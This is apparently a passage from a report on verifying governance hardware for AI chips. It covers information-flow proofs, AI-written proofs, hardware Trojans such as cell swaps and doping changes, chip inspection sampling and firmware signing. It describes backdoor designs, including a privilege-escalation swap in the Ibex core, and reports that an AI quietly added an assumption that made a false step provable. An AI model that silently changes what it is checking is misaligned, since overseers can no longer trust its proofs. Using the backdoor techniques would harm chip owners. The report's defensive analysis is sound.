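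*Hardware Information Flow Tracking*, by Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner, lists malicious circuit changes and timing side channels among the problems the method can detect. The method also produces false alarms. For example, a circuit that compares a secret with itself always gives the same result, but simple tracking rules would still label that result secret. In the toy processor, the permitted bit would set off an alarm, so an engineer has to mark the one place where the secret label may be removed. Reviewers should check these marks especially carefully, because a dishonest designer could add an extra one.

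The best-documented case relevant to governance hardware is OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that can check a computer's firmware at startup and sign attestations. Meza, Restuccia and colleagues (2023), in *Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust*, examined the controller for its one-time programmable memory, which holds data for secure boot and attestation. They labelled the data that should stay secret, specified from whom, and ran the design in a simulator that tracked the labels. IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) reports that they found a potential leak, traced its cause and proposed a fix, and that the OpenTitan team then issued a patch.

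The leak had survived in an open design built for security, so the tracking clearly added something to ordinary review. But a simulation follows labels only for the inputs somebody tries, so it could miss the 64-bit trigger just as ordinary testing would. The work also covered only one component of the chip. As a partial remedy, Meza and Kastner (2023), in *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification*, propose turning the circuit into a graph of possible flows, then measuring the paths, the conditions under which data moves along them, and the rates of flow. An owner could use these measurements to find routes that a set of tests has missed.

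To cover all inputs, engineers can use a formal version of the method:

1. They make two copies of the circuit in software.
2. They give both copies the same public inputs but leave the secret inputs free to differ.
3. A program called a solver searches for any case in which the public outputs differ, apart from the permitted bit.
4. The solver either finds such a case, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

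The solver can find a simple trigger without guessing, by working backwards from the circuit that compares the message with the secret number. A cleverer designer could store only a hash of the trigger, which the solver couldn't feasibly reverse. The solver might then run out of time, and an owner should treat that result as a failure of the design, even if that inconveniences an honest designer.

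### Verified kernels and processors

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a precise specification. Its best-known success in software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the program that controls which other programs can use the processor and memory). A computer-checked proof shows that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code, and the effort at 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines of chip firmware would take about 2,300 person-years to verify.

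A system can meet its specification and still leak data if the specification allows the leak. The seL4 developers later added a separate information-flow proof, which showed that the kernel could keep programs from passing data to each other except where its settings allowed, though the proof didn't cover leaks through timing.

Dalrymple cites HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that software can be free of exploitable bugs. He thinks what remains is mostly labour, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them. He is less certain that anyone can fully secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

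Engineers can prove that a small processor's circuit carries out each instruction as the manual describes. They show that, from any valid state, one instruction changes the right memory and nothing else, and that the new state is also valid. The proof therefore covers programs of any length. This is realistic for a processor that handles one simple instruction at a time. Large processors start many instructions early and predict which ones they will need, so a proof must cover far more states.

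#### Timing

Programs that share a processor can leak data through delays even if neither can read the other's memory. One program fills a cache, a small store of recently used data, and the other can detect that its own data now takes longer to fetch. Researchers working on the seL4 kernel developed a remedy called time protection. The kernel gives each program its own part of any cache it can divide, clears whatever it can't divide before switching programs, and makes each switch take the same time. This works only if the hardware lets the kernel clear everything that affects speed.

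A guarantee processor could avoid most of this by running a single program without a cache, but the time its own calculations take could still depend on the data. Suppose the toy processor compares the total with the limit one bit at a time, starting with the most significant, and stops at the first difference. It will tend to take longer to answer when the total is close to the limit. The designer can fix this by making the processor compare every bit each time and release the answer at a scheduled time.

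A proof about the circuit can confirm the fix if it requires the public outputs to match on every clock cycle, but a proof about C code can't, because C doesn't specify how long each line takes to run.

### Proofs and tests written by AI

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into mathematical claims and proved that the compiled programs would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

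OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

Nobody has to read all 180 million lines, because a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the last. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models, since the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. Proof checking also suits an owner who distrusts the device's maker. The maker can supply a proof written by any AI, and the owner can run a checker on its own computer.

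The results don't prove confidentiality, because a program that copied a key into its output and then exited normally would pass. But attackers commonly use crashes and memory errors to take over a device, so ruling them out would help. The project also worked with compiled code for RISC-V, the instruction set that OpenTitan's processor uses. Similar methods could plausibly soon prove non-interference for the firmware of a simple guarantee processor, although, according to EconoTimes, Claude's proofs assume a single-threaded program in a simplified model of the computer.

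AI-assisted checking of circuits looks less advanced. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used an automated AI workflow to examine one module of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The module receives configuration requests and forwards them to other parts of the chip. The workflow listed what needed protection, found that requests had no field showing who sent them, and generated tests for this weakness.

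In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests. Hasan and colleagues saw 30 of them arrive at other parts of the chip without any check on the sender's authority. The last went to an unused address that they weren't monitoring. The 30 requests all reflect the same missing check, so 30 out of 31 isn't a detection rate. The weakness matters only if an untrusted program can reach the module in a finished chip. Hasan and colleagues conclude that engineers still need to back up an AI's findings with simulation and formal proof. The case shows that AI can help find a particular flaw in an open design, which is much easier than showing that a design contains no hidden function.

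### What a proof takes for granted

#### The right specification

A proof checker doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the one the owner needs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI had to formalise a deliberately false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI quietly added the assumption that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable, because anything follows from an impossible assumption.

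A dishonest designer could do something similar on purpose. A proof that the guarantee processor leaks nothing "when it receives well-formed requests" would not rule out a leak triggered by a badly formed request. The owner's experts therefore have to read every assumption themselves. They can do this because the specification is usually far shorter than the proof, but it takes skill.

#### A faithful model

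The proof is about a mathematical description of the device. If an AI or an engineer writes that description, it may not match the real design. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading AI models wrote descriptions of existing software. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. In one case, Claude essentially described a textbook version of the method instead of the program it was given.

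It is safer to derive the model automatically from the design files, using translation rules that experts have checked. For hardware, the model also has to include parts that designers often treat as black boxes, such as memory blocks and random-number generators bought from other firms. If the model omits one of these parts, the proof does not cover any hidden function in it.

#### Honest design tools

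Even if a design has no hidden function, the software that processes it could add one. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) that inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. When it compiled a new version of itself, it also inserted the code that did this, so neither program's source code showed any sign of the backdoor.

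Reproducible builds are a partial defence. The developers fix every build setting, and independent teams then build the firmware from the same source and check that their results match bit for bit. This exposes a compromised build machine, but not a compromised compiler that all the teams use, because they will all get the same backdoor. They can test for this by compiling the shared compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the final output differs from the compiler they normally use, something is wrong.

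Another solution is to verify the compiler. Mathematicians and programmers have done this for CompCert, a C compiler, though Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Proofs about compiled code, like Claude's, avoid the problem because any backdoor the compiler inserted would be part of the code being examined.

Chip design tools are harder to verify. One program turns the hardware description into logic gates, and others arrange the gates and wires on the chip. A few firms, most of them American, supply the leading tools, so a Chinese owner might reasonably distrust them. Two uncompromised tools will also produce different circuits from the same description, so a bit-for-bit comparison can't show whether a tool has added something. Engineers instead use an equivalence checker, which proves that the gates compute the same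 results as the original description. The checker should come from a different supplier than the tool whose output it checks. Better still, the owner could repeat the non-interference proof on the final gates.

#### No physical effects outside the model

The proof uses a model made of ones and zeros, which leaves out voltage, heat and radio waves. A designer could add a circuit whose only effect is to draw slightly more power whenever a bit of the key is 1. The circuit has no logical output, so the non-interference equation would still hold and an equivalence checker might well not flag it. Reviewers could notice that the circuit has no purpose, but a designer could create a subtler leak by placing two useful wires close enough together for one to disturb the other. Shielding, filters and noise have to limit these physical leaks. The proof also can't show that the factory built the approved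 circuits or that nobody has replaced the firmware since.

### What publishing the design adds

Petrie and Aarne propose publishing both the guarantee processor's design and the code that checks the rules. The main benefit is that a suspicious owner's experts can repeat the work with their own tools. OpenTitan is a good example. Cambridge Network's *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust* explains that Cycuity, the company behind the tracking software, could test the chip's memory controller because the design was freely available. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes the German research institute's investigation of the chip's hardware security with Google and lowRISC, the non-profit that hosts the project.

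Publication also lets rivals check each other's claims. If experts from China, the United States and a neutral country all run the same proof and get the same result, none of them has to rely on another's word. Publication also makes it riskier for a designer to hide something, since anybody might find it years later and trace it to a particular change.

Publishing a design doesn't ensure that anyone will examine it, and publication can't settle doubts like those about Dual EC's built-in constants. An information-flow proof wouldn't settle them either, because it normally treats encryption as a trusted route and assumes that the encryption is sound. Designers of a guarantee processor should therefore have to explain where every built-in constant came from.

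Some parts may also have to stay secret. Petrie and Aarne note that makers of the most secure tamper-proof enclosures publish little about them, probably because hardware defences benefit from obscurity. An owner could therefore have a processor with a public design inside a sensor-filled enclosure with a secret one. That would be tolerable only if the owner could confirm that the enclosure's circuits can wipe keys or disable the chip but cannot send data out.

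### Why a small separate processor is easier to clear

Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated guarantee processor would be much easier to audit than a whole accelerator. It can be smaller, simpler and slower, and its designers can publish its design without revealing an AI chip's trade secrets. They estimate that designing an open one would take 10 to 40 person-years, about the scale of the original seL4 project. OpenTitan could provide a starting point.

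A modern Nvidia GPU, by contrast, reportedly contains between 10 and 40 small management processors, besides the circuits that do the AI work. Petrie and Aarne say that the security logic on these processors appears to be formally verified. That may well be true, but an owner who can't see the design, the specification or the proof can't use the verification as evidence. A complete audit would also have to cover blocks that Nvidia licenses from other companies and might not be free to show anyone.

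Designers could put the guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip, which would make it harder for an owner to tamper with. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping it in a separate block that outsiders can inspect. However, the block would still share power lines, and perhaps a clock, with surrounding circuits that outsiders can't inspect, so a proof about the block would have to assume that those circuits couldn't read its signals.

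The processor may not stay small, either. Petrie and Aarne would like it to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. If rechecking took a proportional share of the chip's 208 billion transistors, the guarantee processor would have about a billion, far too many to study one by one, as hobbyists did with the 6502. They would also like a version built into a network card to encrypt 800 gigabits per second.

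Rushby's approach suggests a way to reduce the work. The designers could put the fast, complicated circuits in one part of the device, and the signing key, the comparison with the limit and the only outgoing port in another, smaller part. The owner would need to prove that the fast part can send data out only through the small part, and then examine the small part in great detail. Even if the fast part contained a hidden function, it could leak no more than the permitted answer, at least through the channels the model covers.

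According to Baker and colleagues, producing thoroughly vetted open designs for chip security features and getting them into leading AI chips are both unsolved research problems. Until leading AI chips use such designs, an owner who shows that a separate guarantee processor has no hidden function must still trust the proprietary AI chip next to it, which can read the same weights.

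## Checking that a manufactured chip matches its design

A proof that a design leaks nothing covers the design files, not the chip the owner receives. Several companies handle the design before it becomes a chip, and any of them could change it. A firmware update cannot remove a malicious circuit once it is in the chip.

### From layout file to package

A design becomes a chip in roughly four steps:

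1. Design software builds the circuit from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform one small logical operation. It saves their positions and wiring in a layout file. Some companies hire an outside design house for this, as HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes.
2. The foundry turns the layout into masks, which work like stencils, with at least one for each patterned layer.
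3. Machines use the masks to print the circuit on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. They also add traces of other elements, called dopants, that determine how each transistor conducts.
4. The foundry or a packaging company tests the wafer, cuts it into separate dies and seals them in packages, often with several dies in each.

An intruder could alter the layout file on its way to the foundry. An engineer at the foundry could change the file, the masks or the doping. A packaging company could substitute a different die. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences against attacks from design through to manufacture and finds that none gives enough protection by itself.

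Experts disagree about how many people would have to know about a covert change to a chip. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally hear about a change to an existing chip's masks, because it needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. But Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, argue that one person with access to the files could swap a cell, and the change would pass through normal production unnoticed. Both may be right, since an intruder would avoid the approval process. The paper trail would also offer little protection if a government had ordered the whole company to cooperate. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) rates the severity of the threat when companies at different stages collude.

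Designers can try to pack a layout so tightly that an attacker has no room to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, defended layouts for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

### Taking a chip apart

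A chip can test itself and compress the results into a short signature, but a correct signature is weak evidence that nobody deliberately changed the chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains that an attacker can design a Trojan so that the altered circuit still produces the expected signature. A dishonest factory could also disable any circuit the designers added to detect Trojans.

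The more thorough method is delayering. A laboratory polishes or etches away one layer of the chip, photographs the exposed surface with a scanning electron microscope, and repeats this down to the transistors. It then compares the pictures with the layout file or with pictures of a "golden" chip that it has reason to trust. A golden chip helps an owner who can't get the layout, which a company like Nvidia would be reluctant to hand over. However, if the factory made the same change to every chip, the golden one would contain it too.

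Delayering destroys the chip, so an owner can't use a chip that has passed inspection. X-ray methods leave the chip intact, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, these methods either need a particle accelerator to produce the X-rays or can't show enough detail.

Delayering is also slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest taking many copies of the chip and stripping each one down to a different layer, so that several microscopes can work at once. Laboratories could also scan only the part that handles security. Even perfect pictures must still be compared with the circuit description that experts reviewed, and Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an unsolved research problem.

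A quicker method is to grind away the silicon from the back of the chip and photograph only the lowest layer. This shows which cells the factory built, but it can miss a change in the wiring above them.

### Forty changes in four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the main public test of the quicker method. It used four chips that Moos had designed earlier, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. Because the chips already existed, a "red team" altered the layout files rather than the chips, making ten changes per chip at random positions. At four of these positions, the chip had a working cell where the altered file showed only filler, and at the other six it had a different cell from the one in the file. A "blue team" had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

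The blue team's software cropped the image of each cell and compared it with another cell with the same label in the layout file. It found all 16 added cells, with 21 false alarms. It also found every swapped cell on the three larger processes but missed three of the six at 28 nanometres.

Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same pictures with a better method. They looked at vias, the small metal plugs that connect one layer to the next and appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the dust and noise. They flagged a cell as suspicious if its dots matched another type better than the type on its label. The table gives both sets of results for the swapped cells.

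| Process | Cells on the chip | Microscope time | Found by Puschner and colleagues | Their false alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | Their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

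People can feasibly check a few hundred false alarms among 3.4 million cells by eye. Dirt caused many of these alarms. A single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The 5,000 alarms at 65 nanometres came mostly from bright flaws in the images that the newer software misidentified as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together.

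Finding all six swapped cells on a chip is encouraging, but a method that missed a third of all swaps would still find all six about 9% of the time. The red team also chose its swaps at random, which a real attacker wouldn't do.

### Cells that look the same

An attacker who had studied the cell library would pick a replacement that looked like the original. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. They overlaid the via patterns of each pair and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning identical.

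The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with a score of 1, and the 90 and 40-nanometre libraries had one each. The closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. Most of the look-alike pairs had opposite functions. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, while a buffer passes its input on unchanged. Yet some inverters and buffers in the 28-nanometre library had identical via patterns. Better pictures of the vias wouldn't help in such cases, and Dorschel and colleagues expect that photographing the lowest metal layer from the front wouldn't help much either.

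They used these pairs to design a backdoor for Ibex, the open-source RISC-V processor core inside OpenTitan. They swapped only two cells at 28 nanometres and three at 65 nanometres, and left the wiring unchanged. The altered processor gave every program the highest level of privilege, so any program could read secret keys or bypass the checks on firmware.

Dorschel and colleagues never manufactured the altered processor, but they had electron microscope pictures of nearly all the cells it used, so they could tell what an inspector would see. The backdoor is always active because it has no trigger, and they acknowledge that it would become obvious as soon as a program attempted a forbidden operation. A decent set of ordinary tests would include such an attempt. A version that stayed dormant until triggered would need many more swapped cells, which would give inspectors more to find.

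Designers can fix this by telling their software not to use any cell that has a look-alike. For the 28-nanometre Ibex, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble anything in the approved layout. Foundries could go further and design libraries in which no two cells share a pattern.

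This remedy covers only one kind of attack. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design has not been compromised when it leaves the designer, and that the attacker only swaps one standard cell for another from the same library. They leave out compromised design software, malicious blocks from other companies, and foundries that alter the masks or the manufacturing process in other ways. They write that no practical defence is feasible if there are no limits on what a foundry might do.

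### From 28 nanometres to an AI chip

Current AI chips are much denser and larger than any of the four in the test. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 on a process from its 5-nanometre family, and the die covers 814 square millimetres. In the 28-nanometre test, imaging just under one square millimetre took 36 hours. At that pace, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image the lowest layer of a single H100, and the H100's smaller features would require sharper images, which take longer to capture.

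The look-alike problem may also get worse. The average similarity between cells was about 0.36 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that it will keep rising as cells shrink. But they studied only one 28-nanometre library and none newer, so their prediction is a guess based on a single increase.

A small, separate guarantee processor is much easier to inspect, especially if its designers choose an old process. At the pace for photographing 28-nanometre chips, a processor of five square millimetres would take about eight days. The designers could exclude look-alike cells from the beginning and publish the layout. However, versions that encrypt all of a chip's network traffic probably couldn't use such an old process.

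### Changes to the doping

A foundry could also change a transistor's dopants so that the transistor is always on or always off. Its shape and wiring would stay the same, so ordinary electron microscope pictures would show nothing unusual. This change could, for example, make a random-number generator more predictable. An outsider could then guess the device's encryption keys without the device sending a hidden message.

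Inspectors can use certain electron microscope techniques to see differences in doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting uniformly good pictures across a whole die would be expensive and difficult. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that targeted delayering may reveal even analogue Trojans, which exploit electrical effects instead of changing the logic. A realistic plan would therefore concentrate on the parts where a small change would do the most harm, such as the random-number generator, the key store and the circuit that controls the outgoing port. An attacker who knew the plan would look for somewhere else to put the change.

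### How many chips to inspect

Delayering destroys chips, so inspectors can check only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contain a change, and an inspection notices the change with probability d, the chance that n inspections all find nothing is

(1 − f × d)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspection always detects an alteration, inspectors must examine 299 chips to bring the chance of finding no altered chips below 5%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. If inspection detects only half of the alterations, the effective fraction is 0.5% and they must examine 598 chips.

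| Altered chips | Inspection notices | Chips to inspect for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Every alteration | 299 |
| 1% | Half of them | 598 |
| 0.1% | Every alteration | 2,995 |
| One chip in 100,000 | Every alteration | 95,000 |

At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues quote, 299 chips cost about $9 million, or 0.3% of the price of a 100,000-chip cluster. That is affordable, but photographing 299 whole AI chips would take too much microscope time. The guarantee processor is only five square millimetres, so ten microscopes could photograph 299 samples of it in about eight months.

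A clean result gives an owner 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the chips are altered, so a cluster of 100,000 could still contain almost 1,000 altered chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets inspectors the goal of confirming that "not many" chips lack the required features. That goal is sensible for a treaty that limits large training runs, but a spy may need only one altered chip.

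If a spy alters a single chip and sends it to a particular buyer, inspectors who examine 299 of 100,000 chips have a 0.3% chance of finding it. To reach 95% confidence, they would have to destroy 95,000 chips. Random selection, as in nuclear inspections, makes it harder to direct the altered chip to a particular server. If X-ray methods become sharp enough, the owner could also scan the chips that handle the most sensitive work without destroying them.

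If every chip is altered instead, the number of samples hardly matters. Inspecting one chip is enough if the inspectors can recognise the change. If they can't, because the change uses a look-alike cell or was already in the layout file, they will miss it in all 299. The figure of 598 assumes that each inspection has an independent 50% chance of detecting an alteration. But if the method can't detect half of the possible alterations, an attacker can choose one of those, and inspecting 10,000 chips would be no better than inspecting one.

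### When the risk of being caught is enough

Inspectors may not need to find every altered chip if the risk of discovery discourages people from altering any. Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for an opponent who will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies similar reasoning to chip owners who break training rules. Under its proposal, inspectors need to check only enough chips to catch at least one from each large training run.

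A simple calculation shows when the same reasoning works against spying. Suppose that a secret is worth G to the cheater, that discovery would cost it L, and that inspectors find the altered chip with probability p. If they inspect before the chip handles any secrets, discovery also prevents the theft, and cheating pays on average only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If L is four times G, a 20% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating a bad bet.

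If the inspectors arrive after the secret has leaked, the cheater keeps G even if they find the chip, so cheating is worthwhile whenever G > p × L. With the same values as before, the chance of discovery has to be at least 25%, which is only slightly higher. But if the secret is worth twice as much as the penalty, cheating is worthwhile even when discovery is certain. A state might easily value a rival's military encryption key that highly. Inspectors should therefore sample each delivery before the owner installs any of it.

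Deterrence is weaker still against someone who alters a single chip. With a 0.3% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be more than 330 times the value of the secret to deter them, even if inspection came first. The penalty may also fall on the wrong party, because an intelligence agency would gain the secret while the chipmaker lost its customers. Inspectors also can't tell from a swapped cell who swapped it. The foundry could blame somebody who intercepted the file, and the designer could blame the foundry. Dorschel and colleagues recommend cryptographic protection for layout files and traceable logs of every change, which would at least narrow down the suspects.

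### Comparing chips from several makers

An owner could instead extend Aarne and Petrie's proposal for rival states, and release a report only if guarantee processors from several makers all produce the same one. Baker and colleagues mention a similar check, in which devices from different suppliers run the same computation so that a backdoor active in only one of them causes a mismatch.

The idea depends on at least one of the makers being honest. *A Touch of Evil* (2017), which describes secure hardware built from untrusted parts, assumes that an attacker can compromise some of the chips but can't get into every maker's supply chain. This assumption is doubtful for the most advanced processes, because very few foundries can make such chips and most designers rely on the same software. It is much more reasonable for older processes, since foundries in the United States, Europe, Taiwan and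 China could each make a version of a simple processor.

Comparing reports doesn't stop a malicious chip from sending data some other way. *A Touch of Evil* assumes that malicious chips may cooperate and may transmit by radio, sound or light. Giving the same secrets to three chips can even increase the risk, because any one of them could transmit the secrets.

Designers can split a signing key among several chips so that they can sign only by working together and no chip ever holds the whole key. A compromised chip could then leak only its own share. Splitting works much less well for model weights, because a guarantee processor usually has to read them in full to check the AI chip's work. Several guarantee processors would therefore still need the same shielding and exit controls as a single one.

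### Programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip of general-purpose logic blocks that the buyer connects into a circuit by loading a configuration file. The manufacturer doesn't know which blocks will hold the signing key, so it can't easily target them with a Trojan. The buyer could make targeting even harder by arranging the circuit differently on each device.

*Building Your Own Trusted Execution Environments Using FPGA* (2022) presents a working system in which users can build their own processor inside an FPGA. They can formally verify that processor instead of trusting a whole proprietary one. They still have to trust the modules that load the configuration and the tools that verify it.

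Those modules are an obvious place for a backdoor, because all FPGAs of the same type contain them and the entire circuit passes through them as it loads. An attacker could insert a Trojan that copied or slightly altered the configuration without knowing what the owner planned to build. A few companies, most of them American, supply most of the world's FPGAs, so a Chinese owner would worry about them much as about any other imported chip. FPGAs are also slower than fixed circuits and use more power. For a small guarantee processor, an FPGA is a reasonable defence against a foundry that wants to target one particular design, but a much weaker one against the FPGA's own maker.

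### Combining the checks

Ilhan and colleagues conclude that manufacturers need several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. In governance hardware, those chips would probably include the guarantee processor and any network card that can read the model's weights.

Checks can also vary within a single batch. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes automatically screening every device by its power use, testing the suspicious ones more closely, and taking only a few apart. Its example is the small controllers in a commercial drone. An AI chip draws far more power, and its consumption changes constantly, so the screening might miss a Trojan of a few cells. The table applies the same idea to a guarantee processor.

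| Check | Chips covered | What it helps to catch | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected layout files and change logs | All | Tampering on the way to the foundry | A dishonest foundry |
| No look-alike cells in the design | All | Swapped cells, once somebody inspects the chip | Changes to doping or wiring |
| Electrical and power tests | All | Changes that affect normal operation | A small dormant Trojan |
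| Pictures from the back | A random sample | Added or swapped cells | Changes to doping or upper wiring |
| Full delayering and doping-sensitive pictures | A few | Most physical changes | A change in one chip outside the sample |

Multiplying the chances of evading each check would be a mistake, because an attacker who knows about all the checks will look for a change that passes every one, and a doping change in a single chip might. Five checks that each miss half of all Trojans would together miss about 3% only if their failures were independent. The checks still leave the attacker with fewer and more difficult options, which is probably the most anyone can expect from them.

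Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral authorities that would verify chips for buyers, and ways of sharing manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. An authority could compare a chip with the maker's confidential layout, which few owners would get to see. Chinese and American owners could then rely on the same inspection. But both would have to trust the authority's staff, and its collection of layouts would greatly help anyone designing a Trojan.

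## Firmware updates and signing keys

Inspectors can clear only the firmware they have examined, and firmware is easy to replace. Suppose they approve a guarantee processor that reads an AI chip's memory, counts operations and reports a yes or no. A month later, its maker issues an update that does the same work but also searches the memory for encryption keys and hides them in the reports. The update needs no new circuits, because the processor already has access to the memory and a way to send reports.

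Banning updates would prevent this, but any bug would then be permanent, and the device couldn't adapt to new rules or training methods. The owner's safety therefore depends on who can change the firmware and what they can't change.

### How a chip decides which firmware to run

Intel (2022) describes how secure boot keeps unapproved firmware from running in the Management Engine, a small separate computer inside most Intel-based machines. In outline:

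1. Intel builds a short program, the boot ROM, into the circuits, together with a hash of its public signing key. Nobody can change either one after manufacture.
2. Intel signs each new version of the firmware with the matching private key. The firmware file contains the signature and the public key.
3. When the machine starts, the boot ROM hashes the public key in the file and compares the result with the built-in hash. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature.
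4. If the signature is valid, the boot ROM starts the first part of the firmware, which checks and loads the rest.

Rollback protection adds a version check. Each release has a security version number, and after an important fix the new firmware can record its number by burning one-way fuses. The chip then won't start any release with a lower number. This stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known vulnerability, but it also stops an owner from going back to a version the owner's experts had approved.

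None of these steps examines what the code does, so whoever holds the private key can give the device any function its circuits allow. They could write an update that enables spying only on chips with particular serial numbers, and anyone who tested it on other chips would find nothing. They could also raise the version number to keep the owner from removing it. They couldn't change the boot ROM or the wiring, or open a network path that the owner had physically blocked.

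An attacker does not always need the signing key. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a flaw in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, their lowest level of updatable code. The flaw, which Google disclosed in February 2025, allowed malicious microcode to load.

An update has no effect until somebody installs it, so the owner can refuse it. Petrie and Aarne describe how a designer could remove that option. The device would need a new licence every three months, say, and each licence would specify the oldest firmware version still allowed. If the licence expired or the firmware was too old, the guarantee processor would stop the AI chip. Licences could arrive by any channel, so an air-gapped device would need them too. An owner who distrusted an update would have at most three months to examine it or challenge it in court.

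### The Intel Management Engine

The owner of a computer with Intel's Management Engine does not control the machine's most privileged code. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote that most Intel chipsets since 2008 had contained a Management Engine, with direct access to the computer's memory, screen, keyboard and network. Intel kept the code secret, and the engine ran only code that Intel had signed.

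The engine has ordinary uses. It helps start the machine, protects copyrighted video, and on some models lets a company's technicians control a computer remotely, even when it is switched off but plugged in. In May 2017 researchers announced a flaw that let attackers bypass the password for remote control on machines where somebody had set it up. According to Techdirt's *Recent Intel Chipsets Have A Built-In Hidden Computer*, the flaw had gone unnoticed for seven years.

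EFF asked Intel to document the engine's modules, let customers audit the code, and offer either an off switch or a minimal version that outsiders could check. The engine already had a hidden setting that disables it after startup, which the security firm Positive Technologies found and described in *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*. In a statement quoted by Notebookcheck, Intel said equipment makers had asked for the setting because a customer was evaluating a US government programme called High Assurance Platform. Intel didn't officially support the setting, and Positive Technologies warned that using it carelessly could leave a computer unusable.

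None of this is evidence that Intel used the engine to spy. But an owner who suspected spying could not read the engine's source code and had no supported way to turn it off. Large customers were not much better off. Techdirt reports that Google wanted to remove the engine from its servers, but that modern Intel systems may not start without it.

A guarantee processor could be more open, since its designers plan to publish the code. An off switch is more awkward, because the verifier wants the device to keep running. One compromise is to let owners switch the device off but make the gap visible in the next report.

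### Can a device limit its own future?

Dalrymple wants to rule out covert surveillance after any future update, and also wants a flexHEG's policies to be changeable about every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. A group of approvers would authorise each change by cryptographic vote, and could vote to change its own membership. Some updates would permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy.

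Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, think such permanent limits are probably infeasible in early versions. The device would need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update and that was essentially perfect from the start. It would also need a formal language for writing rules, precise enough to define terms such as "phoning home" and "backdoor".

The difficulty is deciding how much the language should be able to express. A policy file with only three settings (a compute limit, a list of countries and a reporting date) is easy to check, because no combination of settings can make the device send out model weights. But it couldn't express a new rule such as "models above the limit must pass this safety test". That rule requires the device to run new code, and no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will leak a secret.

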